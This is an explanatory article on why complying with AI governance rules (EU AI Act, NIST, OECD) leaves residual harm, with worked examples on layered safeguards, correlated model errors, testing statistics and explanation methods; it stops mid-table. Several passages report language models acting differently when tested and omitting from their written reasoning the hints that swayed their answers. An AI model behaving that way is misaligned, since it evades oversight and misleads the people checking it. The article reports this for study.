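# Residual risk after AI governance compliance: why explainability, human oversight and similar principles cannot eliminate harm

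## What residual risk is, and what AI governance asks for

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. The term comes from product safety and general risk management, and has appeared in rules for artificial intelligence since the early 2020s. Compliance means meeting the requirements of a law, a standard or a set of principles. It concerns what an organisation does, so it does not rule out harm to a person's health, safety, property or fundamental rights (the rights that constitutions and charters protect, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing). For example, a bank can comply by documenting and testing its credit-scoring model, explaining its scores and having a trained employee oversee it, yet still refuse a loan to an applicant who would have repaid, because the model scored them too low.

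### The vocabulary, by way of a playground

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that keep learning after release, uses a playground as an example. A builder can keep the climbing frame low, lay soft ground under it, avoid sharp edges and put up a notice asking parents to stay close, but children will still fall. According to the paper, the most the builder can do is make accidents very rare and limit the damage they cause.

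The frame's height is a hazard, a possible source of harm, and the broken arm is the harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Inherent risk is the risk before anyone has acted to reduce it, as when the frame stands over bare concrete. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, catch or limit harm, and it may be technical (the soft ground), human (the parent) or organisational (a monthly inspection). Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place.

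Suppose children visit a playground 20,000 times a year and one visit in 1,000 ends in a fall, which gives 20 falls. Over concrete, half of the falls break a bone, so the inherent risk is ten fractures a year. Rubber matting cuts that share to one fall in twenty, which leaves a residual risk of one fracture a year. The matting has prevented nine-tenths of the fractures, the playground passes its inspection and nobody has broken a rule, but about one child a year still goes to hospital. The number of falls stays the same because matting only makes them less severe. If visits double, the expected fractures also double, even though each visit is as safe as before.

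In an AI system the hazard is usually an output, such as a wrong score or a missed obstacle. The definition of risk carries over almost unchanged. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The European Union's AI Act likewise combines the probability of harm with its severity. NIST's description is broader because it covers good consequences as well as bad ones, and can include effects on organisations, society and the environment.

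### Six recurring principles

Most AI governance frameworks share much the same principles under slightly different names, but they differ in legal force. The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are non-binding recommendations. NIST's framework is also voluntary. The EU AI Act is binding law, and its Articles 9 to 15 set strict requirements for AI systems classed as high-risk because of their use or the product they are part of. Most of those requirements fall on the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer, who uses the system in its own work, has separate duties.

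| Principle | What it should prevent | OECD | NIST | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Foreseeable harm that nobody looked for | Part of accountability | The whole framework | Article 9 |
| Data quality | Errors and bias that a model learns from poor data | Traceable datasets, under accountability | Checks on data collection and selection | Article 10 |
| Transparency and explainability | Outputs that users misread and affected people cannot contest | A principle of its own | Two of seven "trustworthiness characteristics" | Article 13 |
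| Human oversight | Machine errors that pass straight into action | Part of respect for human rights | Organisational processes | Article 14 |
| Accuracy and security | Wrong outputs, failure in unfamiliar conditions, attacks | Robustness, security and safety | Three of the seven characteristics | Article 15 |
| Accountability | Harm for which nobody answers | A principle of its own | Shares a characteristic with transparency | Articles 11 and 12 (documentation and logs) |

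The frameworks match less closely than they appear to in a table. Explainability, the degree to which people can be told why a system produced a given output, is a goal in its own right for the OECD and NIST, whereas Article 13 mainly concerns the information a provider owes to deployers. Human oversight means that a person monitors a system and can question, override or stop it. NIST lists it among the processes an organisation should define rather than among the seven characteristics. According to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the OECD text directs oversight at problems caused by misuse, deliberate or not, and by use outside the intended purpose.

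Meeting one principle does not guarantee meeting the others. NIST points out that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, and a system with balanced predictions across demographic groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities. The principles can also conflict. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which affects decisions about fairness.

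### The drafters expected something to remain

NIST and the EU's legislators both acknowledge residual risk in their texts. NIST takes its definition from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management, which defines residual risk as the risk remaining after "risk treatment", the guide's term for applying safeguards. NIST adds that this risk directly affects end users and the wider communities around a system. It therefore recommends that providers document the risk, both to make them think through the risks of release and to let users know what might go wrong.

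NIST also advises against trying to eliminate all risk, because "not all incidents and failures can be eliminated" and an organisation with unrealistic expectations may waste scarce effort on the wrong risks. It leaves each organisation to set its own level of tolerable risk, within the law and the norms of its sector. But it says development and deployment should stop safely if severe harm is imminent or occurring, or if catastrophic risks are present, and should not resume until the risk can be managed.

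The EU's version is a procedure, set out in the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9*. A provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must estimate those risks, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and add any that monitoring reveals after the sale. It must then take measures in a set order, first designing risks out or reducing them as far as technically feasible, then putting controls on those "that cannot be eliminated", and finally giving deployers information and, where appropriate, training. These measures must leave a residual risk, both from each hazard and for the system overall, that "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, and the meaning of the phrase is disputed.

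Paragraph 3 of Article 9 limits the risk-management duty to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information for deployers. Other risks fall outside the duty, however serious they are. Paragraph 8 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set beforehand. Such thresholds allow a certain rate of failure, so if a provider of recruitment software requires 98 per cent of test cases to be correct, the software can get one case in fifty wrong and still pass.

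Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, in particular where they "persist despite the application of other requirements". The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The legislators therefore rely on people to catch what other safeguards miss, while acknowledging that those people may miss it too. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though law enforcement and border authorities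 are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

The thresholds in Article 9 and the assignment of leftover risk in Article 14 serve a purpose only if safeguards are incomplete, so it is hard to read some of this wording as just ordinary legal caution. A legal definition cannot settle how much risk remains.

### What applies, and when

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring. Next come high-risk systems, then limited-risk systems, which are mainly subject to transparency requirements, and finally the many remaining systems, which the Act leaves mostly unregulated. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate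 non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, which are set out in Articles 9 to 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

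The official reason for the delay is that the tools meant to support compliance were late. These include harmonised standards, technical specifications that bring a legal presumption of compliance with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had by then published only one standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU mostly gave itself more time. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and would have liked its substance to change.

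The signed text that the Council of the European Union (2026) published leaves the core safeguards in Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15 unchanged. Two paragraphs of Article 27 changed, but it still obliges certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. Deployers may now cross-refer to an existing data protection assessment or reuse parts of it, and the EU's AI Office must supply a template questionnaire. The rule permitting the use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, which extends the permission beyond providers of high-risk systems to deployers and to other AI systems.

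The amendment's effect on coverage is larger than its effect on wording:

- **Older systems.** A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date stays outside the requirements unless its design changes significantly. As the Council of the European Union text explains, further units of the same type and model share the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
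- **Machinery.** AI in machinery leaves the direct reach of Articles 9 to 15. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- **Other regulated products.** The Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well, provided the overall level of protection does not fall.

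A firm that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could sell it to private employers for years, in full compliance with the AI Act, without meeting the risk management requirements in Article 9.

Because the timetable has not yet required any provider to follow Articles 9 to 15, no one has been able to observe how much harm they prevent. Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from experiments that compare people's decisions with and without a given safeguard, and from earlier systems that public bodies and companies ran under older law. An experiment can isolate one safeguard, but its participants often have little at stake. An earlier system shows real harm to real people, but its operator may have skipped precautions that Article 9 would require, in which case its failures overstate the harm that would remain with a compliant system. NIST also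 released its framework in January 2023 without results on its effectiveness, and listed that evaluation among its future activities.

### The main kinds of harm

| Kind of harm | A hazard that can lead to it | What happens to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | CV-sorting software scores one group's applications too low | A qualified applicant gets no interview |
| Privacy loss | A model infers someone's identity or health from data that looked harmless | Others learn what the person had kept private |
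| Manipulation | A system exploits a user's age, distress or lack of money to steer a choice | The user acts against their own interests |
| Injury and property damage | A surgical robot misreads an image, or a vehicle misses an obstacle | A patient is hurt, or a car hits a person or a wall |

EU law treats these harms differently. It bans harmful forms of manipulation outright, but a biased recruitment tool is legal to sell if its provider has met the high-risk requirements and the residual risk counts as acceptable. Discrimination and privacy loss damage fundamental rights. This damage is harder to measure than a broken bone, and the person who suffers it may not notice, because a rejected applicant rarely sees how the software scored the others. Property is protected least. The Act's definition of a safety component covers danger to property, but Article 9 requires providers to identify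 only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. If an AI system that controls a water network fails and floods an empty warehouse, the provider's risk analysis may never have had to consider the owner's loss.

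## Why several safeguards together still let some harm through

Organisations seldom rely on a single safeguard. The provider of a recruitment tool may test it before release, the employer may have staff review its rejections, and applicants may be able to appeal. Engineers call this defence in depth. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing. None of these stops every infection, but together they cut the risk substantially. The report also illustrates the idea with slices of Swiss cheese, where a solid part of one slice can cover a hole in another. How much harm gets through depends on how much each safeguard misses and how often they all miss the same problem.

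### Multiplying the misses

If safeguards fail independently, an error that slips past one is no more likely than any other error to slip past the next. The expected harm is then a simple product:

expected harms = number of uses × error rate × share the first safeguard misses × share the second misses, and so on

Suppose a tool screens 100,000 job applicants and wrongly rejects 5,000 of them, an error rate of 5 per cent. Reviewers catch 40 per cent of the wrong rejections and so miss 60 per cent. Appeals would catch 20 per cent, since many rejected applicants never appeal, and so miss 80 per cent. (These catch rates are invented for the arithmetic; experiments on human oversight have measured real ones.)

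100,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2,400

The two safeguards together correct more than half of the errors, but 2,400 qualified people still lose their chance of a job. A third safeguard that caught half of the remaining errors would leave 1,200, and a fourth like it would leave 600. Bringing the expected number below one would take twelve such safeguards. Each would cost about as much to run as the one before but catch half as many errors.

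As at the playground, the total also grows with use: at the same rates, 500,000 applicants would leave 12,000 wrong rejections.

The formula simplifies by counting every uncorrected error as one harm of equal weight. Some rejected applicants will already have accepted a better job, while others will be out of work for months. A fuller calculation would include the probability that an error hurts someone and the severity of the harm. It would also count the errors that safeguards introduce, such as when a reviewer overturns a correct decision.

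### When safeguards miss the same cases

Independence is a strong assumption because some errors are hard for anyone to spot. Suppose half of the 5,000 wrong rejections look plausible, for instance because an unusual career path makes a low score seem reasonable. The other half look odd, such as the rejection of an experienced nurse for a nursing post. Reviewers catch 10 per cent of the plausible errors and 70 per cent of the odd ones, while appeals catch none of the plausible errors and 40 per cent of the odd ones. The average catch rates are still 40 per cent for reviewers and 20 per cent for appeals.

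| | Wrong rejections | Left after review | Left after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fail independently | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Plausible errors | 2,500 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Odd-looking errors | 2,500 | 750 | 450 |
| Both kinds together | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,700 |

The extra 300 errors remain because reviewers mostly remove errors that are easy to spot. Three-quarters of the errors that reach appeals are plausible ones, which appeals never catch, so appeals correct only 10 per cent of all the errors they receive.

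In general, the share of errors that two safeguards both miss equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between those rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Here the product is 0.48 and the covariance is 0.06, which gives 0.54, and 54 per cent of 5,000 is 2,700. The covariance would be negative if appeals caught 40 per cent of the plausible errors and none of the odd ones, and only 2,100 errors would then remain. A firm choosing a second safeguard should therefore consider which errors it catches as well as how many.

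Appeals correct 600 wrong rejections when the safeguards are independent but only 300 when they are dependent. A manager who sees few successful appeals in the firm's records may therefore conclude that the tool makes few mistakes, when more of them are going uncorrected.

Safeguards often fail together because they depend on the same thing, such as a data source or an assumption. If a hiring tool misreads a foreign degree as no degree, and both the reviewer and the appeals officer work from the profile it extracted, all three will reject the applicant for the same wrong reason. Similarly, a provider who assumes past hiring decisions were correct will train the tool on them and probably test it against them too, so the test will mark the tool as correct when it repeats a mistake the old recruiters made consistently.

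Even a rare cause that defeats every safeguard at once can account for most of the errors that get through. Five independent safeguards that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in 100,000. But if one error in 100 has a cause that defeats all five, at least one in 100 gets through, about a thousand times as many. Adding a sixth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change that figure.

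Safeguards can also share a model, or use models that make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

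This matters for firms that use one AI system to check another. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking marks the wrong answer as right. Buying the checker from a different vendor helps less than one might expect, and the finding about accuracy suggests that better models alone won't remove the problem.

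The chance to apply elsewhere is also a safeguard, since an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects may succeed with another. In a simulation, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview from any of them. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of them were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all were wrongly rejected.

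Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found a similar pattern in ten newer models, which chose between pairs of applicants in 76 occupations. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually passed over rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable product, to 17.3 per cent after it. If each model independently had an even chance of passing over an applicant, the share would be about 1 per cent. Most of the added agreement probably arose because the models got better at judging who suited the job, but their demographic biases also became more alike. Bone and colleagues conclude that auditing models one at a time is insufficient, because it cannot show whether different models reject the same applicants.

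### What a clean test record proves

Testing before release is meant to establish the error rate in the formula. If the system fails some tests, the provider can estimate the rate directly. But tests for rare and serious harms usually produce no failures, and the risk can still be higher than this result makes it seem.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each test and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

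(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so the true rate could be as high as 300 harms per million uses. It could also be far lower, or even zero. But a system that causes 100 harms per million uses would have a 37 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 tests. The provider needs three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one harm per million uses, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 1.6 per million.

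The car industry uses the same rule. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, sets the distance for test drives at −ln(α) divided by the target rate of hazardous events. α is the accepted chance of passing a vehicle that misses the target, and at 5 per cent, −ln(α) is again about 3. If a hazardous event occurs before the end, the testers may have to modify the system and start a new test, depending on how severe the event could have been. They can't keep driving until the average improves, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe vehicle above 5 per cent.

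In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To demonstrate a reliability R (the chance of completing a mile without a failure) with confidence level C, a car must drive n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles without a failure. If R is set to match that death rate and C is 95 per cent, n is 275 million miles, which agrees with the 3/n rule. The table shows their results for harder questions and for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths.

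| What test driving should show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20 per cent better than for human drivers (with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

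A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. They recommended adding methods such as simulation and pilot studies, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

Ten years later, driverless cars have covered the mileage, though in commercial service. In September 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported on over 270 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered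 about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo publishes no comparison for deaths alone because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure is the minimum needed by a fleet with no deaths at all.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that if zero observed failures count as zero probability of failure, providers benefit from collecting little data. They describe this as a form of "risk hacking", and note that the AI Act leaves much of the risk assessment to providers and deployers themselves. One alternative they discuss is to use an upper confidence bound as the estimate, which gives providers a reason to test more. After 100 tests without a failure,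 a provider would have to assume a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, and after 10,000, up to 0.03 per cent.

### What a test sample leaves out

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests resemble the situations the system will meet in use. Three million failure-free tests on sunny roads give no useful bound on the failure rate in snow. Waymo notes that the cities in its data get no appreciable snowfall, and it leaves motorways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the test-driving rule requires an argument that the chosen routes sufficiently cover hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones. It's hard to see how anyone could fully make that argument for scenarios nobody has thought of.

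Tests miss some risks because people use systems in unforeseen ways. An employer might take a tool that a provider built and tested for ranking applicants and use its scores to decide whom to lay off. General-purpose models are especially exposed because people can ask them to do almost anything. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluations fail to capture the risks of such models in new domains and on novel tasks, and that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when the people searching have limited access or resources. The models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested, so even a realistic test can give the wrong error rate.

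Conditions also change after release, which engineers call drift. An overall error rate is an average across different kinds of case, so it can rise when the mix of cases changes, even if the system does not. Suppose the recruitment tool wrongly rejects 4 per cent of applicants with conventional CVs and 14 per cent of those with unconventional ones. If nine applicants in ten have conventional CVs, the overall error rate is 5 per cent. If the employer then starts recruiting abroad and the share of unconventional CVs rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the overall rate rises to 8 per cent, and the tool wrongly rejects 8,000 of every 100,000 applicants instead of 5,000.

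The safeguards may not keep pace with a rise in errors. If reviewers have time to correct only 2,000 wrong rejections, the share they catch falls from 40 to 25 per cent, leaving 6,000 errors. If appeals still correct a fifth of those, 4,800 people remain wrongly rejected. A 60 per cent rise in the error rate has then doubled the remaining harm.

A second kind of drift changes what the inputs mean. A certificate that once marked out strong candidates may become common, or an employer may reorganise a job so that it needs different skills. The tool then applies an outdated rule. System updates can cause a similar problem by making old test results less informative about the system now in use. Waymo pools the miles driven by successive software releases because separating them would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable, but the current version has driven fewer miles than the total suggests.

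People also adapt to a system. Once job applicants learn that a screening tool rewards certain phrases, they add them to their CVs, and the phrases stop distinguishing good candidates from bad. Applicants who don't know this score lower than their rivals, although their abilities haven't changed. Reviewers may check less carefully after months of mostly correct outputs. Testing before release can't record this behaviour, because people develop it only in response to the released system.

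Monitoring after release can shorten the time a new problem persists, and Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to take account of its findings. But it generally finds the problem only after some people have been harmed. It also works best for harms that leave a record, such as crashes, and can miss a wrongful rejection because an applicant who accepts the decision produces no data.

### Small rates and large numbers

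A rate of 300 harms per million uses is a risk of 0.03 per cent per use, which may be negligible for one person deciding whether to use a system once. But the number of people harmed also depends on how many uses there are. At that rate, a system with ten million uses a year would be expected to cause 3,000 harms a year.

Gasiola and colleagues show that the AI Act's definition of risk has the same ambiguity. It refers to "the probability of an occurrence of harm" without specifying which occurrence counts. The chance that any one interaction causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one does so during the year is much higher, because it accumulates across users and over time. If a harm has a one-in-a-million chance per use, the chance of at least one such harm in three million uses is about 95 per cent. A provider could therefore cite the probability per use to argue for a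 low risk classification, while a regulator could cite the cumulative probability to argue for a high one.

Looking only at the number of people harmed can also mislead. Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles implies about 180 such crashes over 271 million miles, regardless of fault. Human drivers would have had over 1,000 over the same distance. The crash rate is the right figure for deciding which option is safer, but the total is still useful for estimating how many people will need treatment or compensation.

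An average failure rate can also hide harm that is concentrated in one group. In the dependent version of the recruitment example, the tool and its safeguards together fail 2.7 per cent of all applicants. Suppose the 2,250 plausible errors that remain all fall on 10,000 people with foreign qualifications, because neither reviewers nor appeals officers can tell that their scores are wrong. More than one in five of those people would then lose a fair chance at the job, and they may meet the same error at other employers that use a similar model.

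## What explanations reveal and what they leave hidden

When a hiring tool misreads a foreign degree as no degree, a reviewer who sees only a low score has little reason to doubt it. A note that the tool found no degree could expose the mistake. As a safeguard, explainability should help people catch errors that the output alone conceals. How much harm it prevents depends on whether the explanation matches what the system computed and on what people do with it.

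### Three things called explainability

Some models are simple enough to read. A bank might start every applicant at 50 points, add 20 for a steady job, subtract 15 for each late payment and lend to anyone with 60 or more. Anyone can follow that calculation, so the model needs no separate explanation. This works only for small models, since nobody can take in a sum with hundreds of terms.

For models too complex to read, engineers use a separate method afterwards to describe what drove an output. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers three common types. Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed, a counterfactual describes a small change that would have led to a different output, and an example-based explanation shows similar cases. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.)

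Language models can also give reasons in ordinary prose, before an answer or alongside it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note that such text describes why an answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave it.

An explanation is certain to be the calculation itself only when people can read the model directly. An attribution chart or a paragraph of reasons is a separate output, and it can be wrong even when the model's answer is right.

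### LIME on a loan application

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used attribution method. A European Commission experiment on hiring and lending later showed its participants LIME explanations. LIME only sends inputs to a model and records the outputs, so it needs no access to the model's inner workings.

Suppose a bank's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the bank lends at 70 per cent or above. An applicant with two late payments and six months in their job scores 50. LIME explains the score in four steps:

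1. Make copies of the application with some details changed. Here the late payments disappear, the six months become five years, or both.
2. Run every copy through the model and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original. In this example the original has a weight of 1, and each change halves it.
4. Fit a simple formula to the scores, choosing the numbers that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible.

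| Application | Weight | Model's score | Simple formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 50 | 48.7 |
| No late payments | 0.5 | 74 | 76.7 |
| Five years in the job | 0.5 | 56 | 58.7 |
| Both changes | 0.25 | 92 | 86.7 |

The formula that fits best is:

score ≈ 48.7 + 28 (if no late payments) + 10 (if five years in the job)

The bank can now tell the applicant that the late payments lowered the score by about 28 points and the short time in the job by about 10. These figures are approximate because the formula cannot represent the extra points the model adds when both factors improve together. Removing the late payments alone would add 24 points.

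LIME selects the explanation g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the weighted error between the model f and the explanation, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The penalty keeps the explanation short enough to read but makes it somewhat less accurate.

Two details give four combinations, but 20 give more than a million, so LIME tests a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this randomness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) challenges that view and identifies sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

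### Different methods, different answers

SHAP, another common attribution method, averages the effect of each detail over every order in which the details could change. Removing the late payments adds 24 points if done before the job change and 36 if done after, so SHAP attributes 30 points to them. It attributes 12 points to the job, the average of 6 and 18. From a counterfactual explanation, the applicant would learn that with no late payments they would have scored 74 and got the loan.

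These answers are compatible, but a small change to the model makes them conflict. Suppose the model gives 92 to applicants with neither problem and 50 to everyone else. LIME, with the same weights, attributes 14 points to the late payments and 14 to the job, while SHAP attributes 21 to each. A counterfactual shows that fixing either problem alone changes nothing. An applicant told that late payments lowered their score by 21 points might spend years clearing their record and still score 50.

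The explanation methods disagree because each measures something different about the model, not because of an arithmetic error. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati report that researchers have found modern explanation methods inconsistent and contradictory, and ask how far an explanation is merely an argument for a decision. A firm that can choose its method could pick the one that makes its decisions look most reasonable.

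Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model did. To test this, Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable models that used at most ten features for any case, and found that LIME identified over 90 per cent of those features. The result is encouraging, but readable models need no separate explanation. With a complex model, researchers usually do not know which features it used, so they cannot check the explanation in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

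### Whether stated reasons drove a language model's answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, but these steps can omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers often test the faithfulness of the steps by asking a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the hint changes the answer to B, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned doing so less than 20 per cent of the time.

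By analogy, if a postcode sways a model's lending advice as a hint sways its answers, the written reasons may cover income and debts but not the postcode. Someone checking the text for discrimination would then find no sign of it.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four: asking for the answer before the reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with filler. If the answer stays the same despite the filler or mistakes, the written steps probably did not produce it. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning. If a model gives late payments as the reason for a refusal but still refuses when they are removed, that reason was incomplete at best.

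Some of the evidence is positive. Reasoning models are more faithful than models without reasoning training, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Hint tests may therefore understate faithfulness on harder problems, because a model can use a hint without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites 2026 work showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

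Faithfulness varies with the task, so a good result on difficult mathematics is little evidence of faithfulness in a routine loan decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. A firm can use the written reasons to detect problems, but finding none there is weak evidence that none exist.

### Accurate explanations of harmful decisions

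Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. If the applicant with two late payments would have repaid, learning how those payments lowered the score does not get them the loan. Readable models have the same limit. For example, Amsterdam's explainable model for screening welfare applications still showed bias in its pilot.

An explanation prevents harm only if someone acts on it. When a model scores a loan application, for example, the loan officer may overrule the score, the applicant may contest it, or an engineer may fix the model. Most of the experimental evidence concerns people who, like the loan officer, must decide whether to follow a system's output.

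### What explanations do to the people who use them

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. A good explanation should reduce both.

On average, explanations seem to have little effect on accuracy. A meta-analysis of experiments on explainable AI by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 11 comparisons with 999 observations in total. People who saw predictions with explanations did 0.07 standard deviations better than people who saw predictions alone (95 per cent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The data are therefore compatible with a small benefit, no effect or slight harm.

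People given AI predictions and explanations did 0.59 standard deviations better than people with no AI help. The predictions may account for nearly all of that gain, though a vendor could cite it as proof that explanations work. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) warned against crediting explanations with the effect of predictions, after an experiment in which predictions raised accuracy and explanations added no significant improvement.

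Haag's newer meta-analysis is larger, with 7,706 participants in the comparison that isolates explanations. The average benefit was 0.09 standard deviations, which would put a typical person with explanations ahead of about 54 per cent of those without. It was statistically significant overall, but the better studies found less:

| Risk of bias in the study | Benefit of adding explanations (standard deviations) |
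|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Feature attribution, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly from one another. Haag also found that results varied between studies, so explanations may help in some settings and do harm in others, even though the average effect is small.

Language models can write explanations that are far more fluent than a chart of feature weights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people make decisions. They recruited 320 people online and divided them equally among eight conditions. Half judged whether a person's income exceeded a threshold, and half judged whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases.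 Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03). Neutral explanations increased this most clearly. Reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on correct ones, and in some cases more.

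An invented example shows how reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a system is right in 70 cases out of 100.

| | Predictions only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
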